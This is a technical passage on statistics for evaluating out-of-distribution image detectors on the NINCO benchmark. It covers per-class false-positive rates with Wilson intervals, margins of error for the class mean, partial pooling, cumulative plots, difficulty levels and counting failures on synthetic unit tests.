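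The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed at that true rate. Where p is the observed rate and z = 1.96, its ends are

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For donuts, p = 0.84 and n = 100. The centre is (0.84 + 0.0192) / 1.0384 = 0.827 and the half-width is 0.072, so the interval runs from 76% to 90%. If the detector accepts none of the images, the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.7% for 100 images. Getting it below 1% would take 381 images with none accepted.

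NINCO has 64 classes, which range from 31 to 176 images. Thirty-five classes have exactly 100 images, and 11 have fewer than 70. The results below are for the vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance. The counts were calculated from the published rates and class sizes.

| OOD class | Accepted / images | FPR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 89 / 91 | 97.8% | 92.3% to 99.4% |
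| Donuts | 84 / 100 | 84.0% | 75.6% to 89.9% |
| Two-toed amphiuma (a salamander) | 121 / 176 | 68.8% | 61.6% to 75.1% |
| Horse hoof clam | 19 / 31 | 61.3% | 43.8% to 76.3% |
| Dusky flathead | 3 / 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| *M. wesenbergii* | 1 / 33 | 3.0% | 0.5% to 15.3% |
| Gramophone | 0 / 56 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 6.4% |

A 95% interval misses the true rate about one time in twenty, so about three of the 64 intervals will probably miss. An evaluator who wants at least 95% confidence that all 64 contain their true rates can replace 1.96 with 3.36, which widens the interval for donuts to between 68% and 93%. The wider intervals help a reader who scans the list for failures, but a reader interested only in donuts doesn't need them. Even with wider intervals, the highest of many noisy rates tends to overstate the true rate for its class.

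The formula also assumes that the images in a class are independent, but five photographs of the same seal on the same beach are not. If a class of 100 images consists of 20 such groups, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the class carries about as much information as 33 independent images. The interval for an FPR of 84% would then run from about 68% to 93%.

*Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether language models refer people to professional support, had a similar problem because it used five rephrasings of each questionnaire item. It averaged the results within each of 42 symptom groups and treated the 42 averages as the data. This is deliberately cautious because it counts all the prompts about one symptom as a single observation. An evaluator of OOD images can likewise average the results for each photographer or individual animal, if the image records identify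 them.

### Two margins of error for the class mean

The class-mean FPR for the same detector is 27.5%. Its margin of error depends on what we imagine repeating.

Suppose we collected new images of the same 64 classes. The only source of variation would then be the choice of images, and the standard error of the mean over K classes would be

SE (fixed classes) = (1/K) √( Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k ).

If every class had 100 images, the published class rates would give the mean FPR a standard error of 0.42 percentage points. The actual class sizes raise it to 0.47 because some small classes have rates near 50%, where sampling error is largest. The 95% margin is about ±0.9 points, not counting any error in the threshold.

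Now suppose instead that someone drew 64 new classes from the population that supposedly produced these ones. The calculation treats each class rate as one observation:

SE (sampled classes) = s / √K,

where s is the standard deviation of the class rates. Here s is 29.6 points, so the standard error is 3.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 35%. More photographs would hardly narrow it. With unlimited images of each class, the standard error would fall only from 3.71 to 3.68.

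Recent work on language models mostly favours the wider margin. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as draws from a larger, unseen population. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, he adds up the products of the deviations within each group so that related questions don't count as independent evidence. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. With classes of equal size, his formula gives practically the same answer as s/√K. Treating NINCO's 5,879 images as independent draws would give a standard error of about 0.58 points. Allowing for the classes makes it more than six times as large, whereas the largest increase in Miller's three examples is about threefold.

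Two publications from 2026 take the same approach to grouped items. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups instead of single items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a model in which each group has its own random shift, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance is the same for all groups. It warns that this variance is only an average if items are much more alike in some groups than in others. OOD classes would probably differ in this way too, since a detector may give similar results on all fur seal images but mixed results on images of doors.

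Which margin to report depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguish "benchmark accuracy", performance on the items in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar items. They tested 22 language models and note that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. They ask evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating.

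For NINCO, the fixed-class margin is easier to defend. The sampled-class margin assumes that the 64 classes were drawn at random, but Bitterwolf and colleagues say they were not, and a standard error doesn't account for the bias from favoring difficult classes. The wider, sampled-class margin suits randomly drawn classes like those of ImageNet-1K-OOD better, if contamination is ignored.

The 3.7-point standard error is still useful because it shows how much the mean depends on the class list. Leaving out the fur seals alone would lower the mean from 27.5% to 26.4%, a change larger than the fixed-class margin of error. An evaluator can publish both standard errors if the assumption behind each is stated next to it, for example "0.5 points for new images of these classes; 3.7 points if the classes were a random sample." Neither is enough to determine which of two detectors is better, because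 detectors tested on the same images require a paired comparison.

### Partial pooling

An evaluator with very small classes can borrow information from the other classes. Partial pooling pulls each class's observed rate towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the class has few images:

adjusted rate = w_k × (observed rate) + (1 − w_k) × (class mean), with w_k = B / (B + V/n_k).

B is the variance of the true rates between classes, and V is the average variance of a single accept-or-reject outcome within a class. If the true rates differ a lot between classes, B is large and the observed rates barely change.

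The method has worked well where small groups are common. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) examined AI systems' performance by gender, age and ethnicity. One test set had 5,000 patients but only six Hispanic women over 80, and a quarter of its 32 subgroups had fewer than ten people. A regression that shares information between related groups, such as groups of the same age, gave considerably more accurate estimates than those made separately for each group, especially for small groups. The regression introduces some bias but improves accuracy by reducing variance. Clinical trials use similar methods, and *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that these methods can predict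 results better than standard estimates do.

The adjustment makes little difference for NINCO. From its published rates, written as fractions, B is about 0.087 and V about 0.113. A class with 100 images keeps 99% of the weight on its own data, so the donut rate would move from 84% to about 83%. The rate for the horse hoof clam, which has 31 images, would move from 61% to 60%. If there were only five donut images and four were accepted, the rate would move much further, from 80% to 69%.

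Partial pooling can also hide the kind of failure that a class-by-class evaluation is meant to find. Suppose an evaluator assumes that a good detector's class FPRs vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the detector then accepts nine out of ten images in one small class. The formula gives the class's own data a weight of 0.36, so the adjusted FPR is 35%. This is well below the Wilson interval from those ten images, which runs from 60% to 98%. Estimating the spread from data that include this class would reduce the shift toward the mean but not remove it.

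In *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), trial statisticians expect shrinkage to give more biased estimates for subgroups that differ from the overall result. One of their simulated scenarios includes a single subgroup in which the treatment has no effect, to test how often each method still identifies it.

In OOD detection, overlooking a class that the detector wrongly accepts is usually worse than flagging one that it correctly rejects. Adjusted rates can therefore supplement the observed rates but should not replace them. Adjusted rates are safest when the goal is a low total error across many tiny classes and nobody will act on the rate for any single class.

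### Whether class results are too noisy to publish

People usually object to publishing results for single classes because a few dozen images provide little evidence and readers will mistake chance differences for real ones. Evaluators of other AI systems often act on this worry by dropping small subgroups or merging them into a category such as "other". Herlihy and colleagues describe this practice and warn that harms to those groups can then go unnoticed.

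With around 100 images per class, FPRs are too imprecise to rank classes that have similar rates. The same detector accepts 84% of the donuts, 82% of the marbled newts and 82% of the glasses of milk, but this difference is too small to show that donuts are the hardest of the three. FPRs are even less precise when a set has only a handful of images per class, so the evaluator should merge similar classes before seeing the results.

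Sampling noise does not justify withholding NINCO's class results, because it accounts for less than 2% of the variance between the observed class rates. The rest reflects real differences between classes, so a reader can conclude that this detector fails on fur seals and works on gramophones. Publishing "84 of 100, interval 76% to 90%" takes little more space than "84%" and lets readers judge how far to trust the number. A mean published alone is computed from the same noisy measurements but gives readers no way to examine them.

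## Plotting and reading the distribution over classes

A list of 64 false-positive rates is hard to take in, and a reader who wants to compare several detectors has several such lists. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore draw each detector as a curve. The horizontal axis is the FPR, from 0% to 100%, and the height of the curve at a value x is the share of OOD classes with an FPR of x or less:

F(x) = (number of classes with FPR ≤ x) / K,

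where K is the number of classes. To draw the curve, sort the class rates from lowest to highest, start at the left and go up by 1/K at each rate. With NINCO's 64 classes, each step is about 1.6 percentage points high.

A perfect detector's curve rises to 100% at the left edge. If a detector assigned scores at random, its curve would stay near zero until an FPR of about 95% and then rise sharply. Good curves therefore run close to the top left corner. The height at an FPR of 10% is the share of classes in which the detector accepts at most one image in ten. The curve reaches 50% at the median class FPR and 100% at the worst-class FPR. It is steep where many classes have similar rates and flat where no class has a rate in that range.

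### Why the area above the curve equals the class mean

Give each class a horizontal strip of height 1/K and stack the strips in order of FPR, with the lowest at the bottom. The curve cuts each strip at that class's FPR, p_k. The part to the left of the cut lies above the curve, and it is p_k long and 1/K high. Adding up these parts gives the class-mean FPR:

∫₀¹ (1 − F(x)) dx = (1/K) Σ ∫₀¹ 1[x < p_k] dx = (1/K) Σ p_k,

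where 1[x < p_k] equals 1 if x is below p_k and 0 otherwise.

In the invented example, the strips for donuts, spring rolls and deserts contribute 30, 3.3 and 1.7 percentage points, which add up to the class mean of 35%. The donut strip is the long one across the top of the plot.

Changing the heights of the strips gives other weighted averages. If each strip's height is its class's share of the images, the total area is the pooled FPR. Someone building a food sorter could make the food strips taller to give those classes more weight.

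Two curves can have the same area above them and very different shapes, so detectors with equal means can distribute their errors very differently.

### The 64 classes of NINCO

For the vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, the class-mean FPR is 27.5%, but the median, calculated from the published class rates, is only 14.8%.

| FPR of the class | Classes | Share of the class mean | Examples |
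|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 29 | 5% | Gramophones (0%), French fries (3%), scissors (9%) |
| Above 10%, up to 50% | 18 | 25% | Staplers (11%), sky (28%), Pampas deer (46%) |
| Above 50% | 17 | 69% | Caracals (53%), doors (60%), glasses of milk (82%) |

The curve rises steeply at first, with 45% of the classes at an FPR of 10% or less. It reaches 67% at an FPR of 30% but only 73% at an FPR of 50%. The remaining 27% of the classes have FPRs spread from 50% to 98%. Only five classes have an FPR within five points of the 27.5% mean, so the mean is a poor guess for almost any one class.

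The table also shows that halving the FPR in the 17 hardest classes would lower the mean by 9.5 points, compared with less than one point for the 29 easiest classes.

Many of the hardest classes look like an ID class. Besides mistaking fur seals for sea lions and donuts for bagels, the networks confused cat-faced spiders (91% accepted) with barn spiders, chicken quesadillas (73%) with burritos, and spaghetti bolognese (69%) with carbonara. Some of these pairs are difficult for people too, but the photographs contain enough information to separate them. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave the fur seal pictures to a vision transformer trained on the ImageNet-21K classes, which include "fur seal". It labelled 92% of them correctly and 6% as sea lions.

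Other failures depend on the scoring method. Mahalanobis distance accepted 80% of the high heels and 60% of the doors, whereas max-logit on the same network accepted 35% and 26%. ViM did best on the fur seals but still accepted 76% of them. An engineer might reduce the errors on high heels by changing the score, but the seals probably need a different model or extra training data.

### Performance profiles, the older form of the plot

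Researchers who test optimization software, which searches for the best values of a set of variables, have used a similar plot for more than twenty years. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, Dolan and Moré (2002) objected to averages because a few very difficult problems could dominate them. Counting how often each program came first avoided this problem but did not show how far ahead it was. Quartiles kept some of that information, but in Dolan and Moré's tests the values jumped sharply from one quartile to the next.

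Their solution was to take each problem p and divide the time that program s needed by the time of the fastest program:

r(p, s) = t(p, s) / (shortest time of any program on p).

The performance profile of a program plots the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ against τ. Its height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the program was the fastest, and the height at which it finally levels off is the share it solved, so readers can compare programs on both speed and reliability in one plot. On a set of control and estimation problems, LOQO was the fastest on about 61%, while SNOPT was the fastest less often but solved over 90%.

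*Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) mentions earlier work with graphs similar to performance profiles but credits Dolan and Moré with making performance profiles mainstream. They are still among the most widely used tools for comparing optimization algorithms, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026).

The OOD plot uses the FPR itself instead of its ratio to the best result. The ratio is undefined whenever the best detector accepts no images, and it would treat 1% against 3% the same as 30% against 90%. Adding a detector to the comparison could also change the other detectors' ratio curves, but would leave their raw FPR curves unchanged.

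Dolan and Moré point out that changing the result on one problem moves a profile by at most 1/n, where n is the number of problems. This is an advantage when rating software, because no single odd problem can decide the outcome. For an OOD detector, however, it makes a serious failure on one class easy to miss. If the detector rejected every Galápagos fur seal instead of accepting 98% of them, no point on its curve would move by more than 1.6 percentage points. The evaluator can make such failures visible by writing the names of the worst classes beside the top of the curve.

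Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, applied the idea to programs that learn by trial and error, such as those that play Atari games. They plot the share of training runs that score above each value, so higher curves are better and the area under the curve is the mean. They add an uncertainty band by repeatedly resampling each game's runs with replacement and recomputing the curve. An OOD evaluator can resample the images in each class the same way, and the band then has the same meaning as the fixed-class margin of error.

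Small classes distort the curve as well as making it uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues show that a plot of each game's average score is a biased estimate of the true distribution, and they recommend plotting single runs instead. Plotting single images wouldn't help here, because a detector either accepts or rejects each one, so the plot would show only the overall rate. Suppose a detector's true FPR is 10% in every class and each class has five images. About 59% of the classes would then have an observed FPR of 0%, 33% would have 20%, and 8% would have 40% or more. The classes would appear to differ widely even though their true rates are the same. With around 100 images per class, as in NINCO, the effect is small.

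Their preferred summary, the interquartile mean, drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. This suits OOD detection less well than their own field, where the extremes are often a few games with enormous scores or a few lucky runs. Applied to the 64 class rates of the vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, it would give about 18% and leave out the 16 classes on which the detector did worst, including fur seals and donuts. Tail averages, which keep only the worst classes, are more useful to an evaluator interested in failures.

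### What crossing curves show

One detector stochastically dominates another if its curve is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. At least as large a share of its classes then meets any limit the reader might set. Agarwal and colleagues say this is rare in benchmarks with many tasks because the curves usually cross. On Atari games, for example, the program IQN had more scores above any threshold higher than twice the human average, while another program, Rainbow, did better at lower thresholds.

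On NINCO with the vision transformer, max-logit had a much lower mean false-positive rate over classes than MSP, and its median was about 29% against about 53%. But each method accepted more than 85% of the images in nine classes, and max-logit had slightly more classes above 90% than MSP. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that max-logit has no advantage on hard classes and that its better mean comes mainly from easier ones.

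Each detector's classes are sorted separately, so the curves can't show that max-logit helped with some of MSP's hard classes and made other classes hard. Only six of the nine hardest classes are the same for both methods. Of the other three on MSP's list, max-logit sharply cut the FPR on two, from 97% to 41% on Windsor chairs and from 97% to 33% on the cyanobacterium *M. wesenbergii*. It did worse than MSP on several animals, and three of them joined its worst nine: the two-toed amphiuma (76% to 91%), Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo (68% to 88%) and the California slender salamander (76% to 86%).

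For the same reason, a curve that is higher everywhere doesn't guarantee an improvement in every class. On this network, Mahalanobis distance has a higher curve than MSP at every FPR, but it accepted 80% of the high heels and MSP accepted 46%. A company that needs to reject pictures of high heels would be better off with MSP.

### Equal means and opposite failures

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, an image model with a different design from the vision transformer. With a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, max-logit and ViM had almost the same class mean.

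| OOD class | Max-logit | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed silverfish | 17% | 94% |
| Shuttlecock | 7% | 76% |
| Gramophone | 0% | 61% |
| Dreamfish | 63% | 11% |
| Cupcakes | 85% | 10% |
| Mean of all 64 classes | 41.1% | 41.5% |

Sampling error cannot explain these gaps. Max-logit accepted 68 of NINCO's 80 cupcake pictures, and ViM accepted 8. The 95% Wilson intervals for those rates are 76% to 91% and 5% to 19%.

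The two curves would show that ViM's performance varies more across classes than max-logit's. ViM has at least twelve classes with an FPR of 10% or less and eleven above 80%, while max-logit has six in each range. ViM's curve is therefore higher on the left and lower on the right, and the differences in area cancel almost exactly.

But the curves don't show that the silverfish and the cupcakes changed places. Two detectors could have identical curves while failing on different classes, if one accepted every silverfish and no cupcakes and the other did the reverse. An evaluator can show such differences by listing the classes along one axis and marking both detectors' rates for each class. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew such a chart for Mahalanobis distance on the vision transformer and on ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt rarely did better on the classes where the transformer failed, and it also failed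 on others. For example, it accepted 92% of the silverfish, while the transformer accepted 8%.

### Ordering classes by difficulty for each model

Another way to show the distribution is to divide the classes into levels of difficulty and report one result per level. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, did this for 525 image classifiers. Their method defines difficulty separately for each model and scoring method:

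1. Take at least 200 images from each of thousands of ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K, and set 150 aside for estimating difficulty and 50 for testing.
2. Average the detector's scores on the 150 images. A high average means a hard class.
3. Sort the classes by that average and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list.
4. Pick eleven windows, from the easiest (level 0) through the median (level 5) to the hardest (level 10), and compute the AUROC on the test images in each.

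Galil and colleagues also sort the classes separately for each detector, as in the cumulative plot, but they use different images for sorting and testing. This keeps chance errors in the sorting from exaggerating the results for the hardest classes, though few OOD sets have enough images per class to split.

The levels revealed differences that an average would have hidden. The best version of CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, had a higher mean AUROC over the eleven levels than 96% of the other models, but it was below the median at the hardest level. Galil and colleagues suspect that CLIP confuses classes with similar names as well as classes that look alike, such as different kinds of butterfly.

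They also found that models usually rank in a similar order from level to level, and concluded that checking a few levels is normally enough when the scoring method stays the same. This holds for most of the range. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) is 0.846 between levels 0 and 5 but only 0.376 between levels 0 and 10, so results on easy classes poorly predict which model handles the hardest ones best.

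A drawback of comparing models this way is that "level 5" contains different classes for different models. Most OOD classes appeared at every level for one model or another. Galil and colleagues argue that comparisons at the hardest level are still valid. Suppose model A does better on its own hardest classes than model B does on its own. A must do at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, so it also does better than B on those classes.

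The argument holds only if A's hardest group is the one with A's lowest AUROC, but the groups are formed by average score, which doesn't guarantee this. A mirror-image argument exists for the easiest group, but there is none for the levels in between. Ordering by difficulty is therefore better for describing one detector than for comparing two.

Contamination is a bigger problem. In the audit of 400 images from this test set, COOD, 38.2% showed an ID object. A good classifier gives such images high scores, so the sorting will tend to push contaminated classes towards the hardest levels. Galil and colleagues report that all the models perform close to chance at level 10. Some of the images are truly difficult, such as those of the viceroy butterfly, which every model classified as a monarch more than half the time. But heavy contamination would also produce an AUROC near 50%. An evaluator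 who uses this method should inspect the images at the hardest level first.

### What to publish

The plot belongs in the main text because it shows the whole distribution in little space. A reader can follow about five or six curves at most, so a study with more detectors should plot the leading ones and a baseline such as MSP. Sorting hides which class each point represents, but naming the three to five worst classes beside each curve restores much of that information.

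The plot should be accompanied by the full table of class results, with the number of images and the number accepted for each class and detector. Dolan and Moré call leaving such tables out "a gross omission" for small test sets but admit that they become overwhelming for large ones. A table of NINCO's 64 classes fits on a page, and results for hundreds of classes can go in a data file.

The most useful thing to release is the score of every input, including the ID inputs that set the threshold. For one detector on NINCO and ImageNet's validation set, this is a file of about 56,000 lines, each with an image identifier, a class label and a score. Other people can then try another threshold, remove an image found to be mislabelled, or split a class for their own application without running the model, none of which is possible with the class rates alone. Agarwal and colleagues similarly ask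 authors in their field to publish the results of every run, and have released their own.

They also see why researchers might resist more careful reporting. It usually leads to more modest claims, and researchers have little reason to volunteer it unless conferences and reviewers ask for it. A new scoring method with a better mean is easier to present than one that improves 50 classes and makes 14 worse.

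### Practice since 2023

NINCO's creators have also relied on the mean. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) tests 296 vision transformers and plots each one's mean FPR on NINCO against its accuracy. Using the mean is understandable because 296 cumulative curves would be unreadable, and the paper does report the synthetic unit tests separately. Its best detectors had a mean FPR just under 30%, about the same as the 2023 record, but these plots don't show whether those detectors failed on the same classes.

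In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed a score based on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, and used NINCO as one of several OOD datasets. Rozumnyi and colleagues also used NINCO as one of several test sets and reported the best FPR on each. These papers are too few to establish how common class-level reporting has become, but they show that researchers have used NINCO's images without always reporting results the way its creators recommended.

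The class rates from 2023 describe older detectors, and a current one may fail on different classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues' best result on NINCO was 16.9%, more than ten points below the earlier record. Some of that improvement must have come from the hard classes, because the 17 classes with rates above 50% in 2023 contributed 19.1 points to the class mean. A detector that still failed on them as often would have a rate of at least 19.1%, even if it made no other errors. Pooling the images instead of averaging the classes lowers that minimum to 18.4%, which is still above 16.9%. But the 16.9% figure alone doesn't show which of the 17 classes improved, and the new detector might still accept nearly every fur seal.

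## Counting failures on simple tests

Besides its photographs, NINCO has 17 unit tests made of simple synthetic images. The term "unit test" comes from software engineering, where it means a check that one small part of a program works. Bitterwolf and colleagues expect any good detector to reject these images.

An FPR of 20% would be a good result for donuts, but it is alarming for plain single-colour images, which contain no object. A mean treats the two results alike, so it can hide failures on simple tests. For the vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, adding a 65th class with an FPR of 20% would lower the class mean from 27.5% to 27.4%, and the failure would look like a slight improvement.

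Adding all 17 tests would distort the mean much more. ViM on the same network accepts every white image and 46% of the grey ones, but almost nothing in the other 15 tests. Adding them would lower its mean from 32.6% to about 28%. Even a separate mean over the 17 tests would be only about 9%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore leave the unit tests out of both the mean and the cumulative plot, and count failures instead. A detector fails a test if its FPR exceeds a limit that the evaluator chooses (they suggest 10%), and a strong detector should not fail any.

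### The 17 tests

Each test has 400 images, with the sizes and file formats of randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. The tests fall roughly into four families.

- **Single colours:** all black, all white, a random shade of grey, and a random colour.
- **Stripes:** three stripes in random colours, three stripes in which red, green and blue are each fully on or off, and sets of 4 to 20 horizontal or vertical stripes.
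- **Pixel noise:** three kinds of random pixels, and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled. In one kind, called Rademacher noise, each colour channel of each pixel is fully on or fully off.
- **Smooth patterns:** three versions of blurred noise, shuffled photographs that have then had a blur applied, and coloured blobs on black.

The 400 black images are in effect one image repeated, because they differ only in size and file format, and the software resizes every image before the network processes it. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried 11 scoring methods on five pretrained convolutional networks, and the FPR on black images was exactly 0% or 100% in all 55 combinations. Intermediate rates are possible for the grey, coloured and noisy images because those images vary.

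### Results on 26 networks

The table below shows four scoring methods on two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The cosine score measures how closely the direction of an input's feature vector matches the average for any ID class.

| Network and score | Black | White | Grey | Random colour | Horizontal stripes | Failures out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0 |
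| Vision transformer, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% | 0% | 2 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Vision transformer, cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% | 1 |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% | 4 |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% | 4 |
| ConvNeXt, cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

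Mahalanobis distance fails none of the tests on the transformer but accepts every black, white and grey image on ConvNeXt. On a ConvNeXt without pretraining, it also accepts every random single-colour image. The tests can also distinguish between detectors with nearly equal class means. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, max-logit fails none of the tests and ViM fails four.

ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, while the cosine score did so on only seven. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole, was still one of the few methods that beat MSP fairly consistently on NINCO's photographs.

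These totals do not justify avoiding ViM or Mahalanobis distance altogether. On BiT-m, another pretrained convolutional network, both passed all 17 tests while MSP failed 11. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend examining each detector individually. They also say the three distance-based methods can be trusted on transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but that claim is too strong for ViM, given its result on white images.

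The main practical concern is that a broken or blocked camera could produce black, white or grey images. If someone covered the lens of a system using ConvNeXt with Mahalanobis distance, the detector could accept every frame, and the classifier would keep assigning ImageNet categories. Real dark frames usually contain some sensor noise, so an evaluator with access to the camera should also record frames with the lens covered.

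### Choosing the failure limit

The 10% limit is a convention, and changing it can reverse a comparison. The next table shows two scores on a smaller pretrained ConvNeXt. KL-Matching compares the classifier's predicted probabilities with the average prediction for each class. The table includes every test on which either score's false-positive rate exceeded 10%.

| Unit test | KL-Matching | ViM |
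|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 100% |
| White | 0% | 100% |
| Grey | 0% | 100% |
| Random colour | 1.8% | 13.0% |
| Shuffled photographs | 27.0% | 0% |
| Horizontal stripes | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Three random colours | 17.8% | 1.2% |
| Three on-or-off colours | 16.8% | 5.2% |
| Shuffled and blurred photographs | 16.5% | 0% |
| Blobs | 13.2% | 0% |
| Blurred noise, channels scaled separately | 12.0% | 0% |
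| Blurred noise, channels scaled together | 11.0% | 0% |
| **Failures at a 10% limit** | **8** | **4** |
| **Failures at a 20% limit** | **2** | **3** |

ViM appears better with a 10% limit, where it has half as many failures as KL-Matching, but KL-Matching appears better with a 20% limit because six of its failures were between 10% and 20%. ViM accepts every black image whichever limit is used. An evaluator should fix the limit before seeing any results and publish all 17 rates, which take up little space.

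The limit can reasonably depend on the consequences of an error. Suppose a faulty camera produces 30 frames per second, each with a new pattern of noise. A detector that just meets the 10% limit would accept about three of them every second. That may be tolerable if the system needs consistent results from many frames before acting, but it is much too high if one accepted frame can trigger an action. For a fixed black frame, the detector will normally give the same result every time, so only a 0% limit is useful.

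An evaluator could therefore set a stricter limit for tests that resemble likely faults, such as dark frames and sensor noise, and keep 10% for coloured stripes. Also reporting the count at the usual 10% would let readers compare the results with other studies.

### Results close to the limit

With 400 images, the 95% Wilson interval for an observed FPR of 10% runs from 7.4% to 13.3%. If the detector accepts between 29 and 51 of the images, the interval includes 10%, so we can't tell from the test whether the true rate is above or below that limit.

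Two of KL-Matching's eight failures are in this range, at 11.0% and 12.0%. Its result on Gaussian noise, 8.5%, is also in the range but counts as a pass. Reporting "eight failures" therefore makes the count look more certain than it is. An evaluator can mark such results as undecided or, more cautiously, pass a detector only if the whole interval is below the limit. With 400 images, a detector would then pass only if it accepted no more than 28 of them.

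Synthetic tests are easier to enlarge than photographic ones, because the recipes are public and new images take almost no effort to generate. About 3,500 images would distinguish an observed rate of 11% from the 10% limit. But extra copies of the black image would add no information, and the interval has no useful meaning for that test.

### Near-duplicate tests

One weakness can produce several failures. ConvNeXt with Mahalanobis distance fails four tests. Three of the failures, on black, white and grey, may have the same cause. The fourth is on Rademacher noise, with an FPR of 42.5%. Adding ten more shades of grey as separate tests could raise the count from 4 to 14 without revealing a new weakness.

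Merging similar tests would create a different problem by hiding some failures. The same detector fails on plain images close to black, white or grey, but it accepts only 2.8% of images in a random single colour, because random colours are rarely close to those three. Someone who saw only the random-colour result might conclude that the detector handles plain images well. Bitterwolf and colleagues keep the apparently redundant tests for this reason.

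A sensible compromise is to run every test but also count the families of tests with at least one failure. ConvNeXt with Mahalanobis distance has four failures in two families. In the example with the smaller ConvNeXt, KL-Matching has eight failures in three families at the 10% limit, while ViM has four, all in the single-colour family. The family count depends on how the evaluator groups the tests, so the report should list the families.

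### What a count leaves out

A count doesn't show how large each failure is. In the same example, an FPR of 11% on blurred noise counts as much as 100% on black. KL-Matching fails more tests than ViM at the 10% limit, yet its mean FPR over the 17 tests is lower, at under 10% compared with about 20% for ViM. But a mean can be low despite a total failure, since an FPR of 100% on one test and 0% on the other 16 would give a mean of only 5.9%.

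Müller and Hein ran into both problems in their study of vision transformers. They plotted the mean FPR over the unit tests, because a count can take only 18 values and many points would have overlapped. They also tabulated the number of failures for the 54 networks that shared one design and were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With Mahalanobis distance, one network failed 15 tests with a mean FPR of 47.1%, while another failed only 13 with a mean of 58.5%. Two other networks both had a mean of 1.0%, but one failed a test and the other failed none.

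The table also shows that a small change in training can affect the test results. Müller and Hein tested 27 pretrained networks, each fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K at two learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the network. With Mahalanobis distance, every network failed at least six tests at the higher rate, while 18 of the 27 failed none at the lower rate.

| Fine-tuning of one pretrained network | ImageNet accuracy | NINCO class mean | Unit-test failures |
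|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 84.5% | 31.9% | 0 |
| Higher learning rate | 83.9% | 34.1% | 14 |

An evaluator would not have learned of the 14 failures from the accuracy or the result on photographs. Müller and Hein hypothesize that a low learning rate preserves a useful arrangement of features from pretraining.

Passing the tests is weak evidence that a detector works well on photographs. Max-logit failed none of the tests on 53 of the 54 networks, yet its class-mean FPR on NINCO ranged from 43% to 62%. Zero failures is a minimum requirement, and a detector that meets it may still accept most of the donut photographs.

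Developers can also tune a detector to a fixed list of tests. A short rule that rejects any image whose pixels are all the same colour would pass all four single-colour tests. The rule would be useful in a camera system, but it would not fix the detector's other weaknesses and might miss a dark frame with a little noise. An evaluator can guard against such tuning by keeping some tests private or generating new variations after the detector is final.

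Counts from different lists are not comparable either. ICONIC-444, the benchmark by Krumpl and colleagues, has 25 kinds of synthetic image with 500 examples of each, most of them taken from NINCO and earlier work. Three failures out of 25 would not mean the same as three out of 17, and comparing proportions instead would not fix this, because they would depend on which tests were added.

### Unit tests in a 2026 study

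The same team used NINCO's unit tests in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a study of how training affects OOD detection. They applied 21 scoring methods to 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They treated the unit tests as a single "synthetic" category and scored it mainly by AUROC, without failure counts in the main results.

Results varied more across networks and methods on the synthetic images than on near-OOD photographs. This fits Müller and Hein's finding that training choices can determine whether a detector handles simple images. Across all four categories of OOD data, the particular pairing of network and method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the network or the method alone. An evaluator who retrains a network should therefore rerun the unit tests, even if the scoring method stays the same.

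The average AUROC does not show which tests a detector failed. If a detector perfectly separated the images in 16 of the 17 tests from ID photographs but scored every black image above every ID photograph, its average AUROC would still be 94%.

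## Deciding what a mean over unlike OOD classes can stand for
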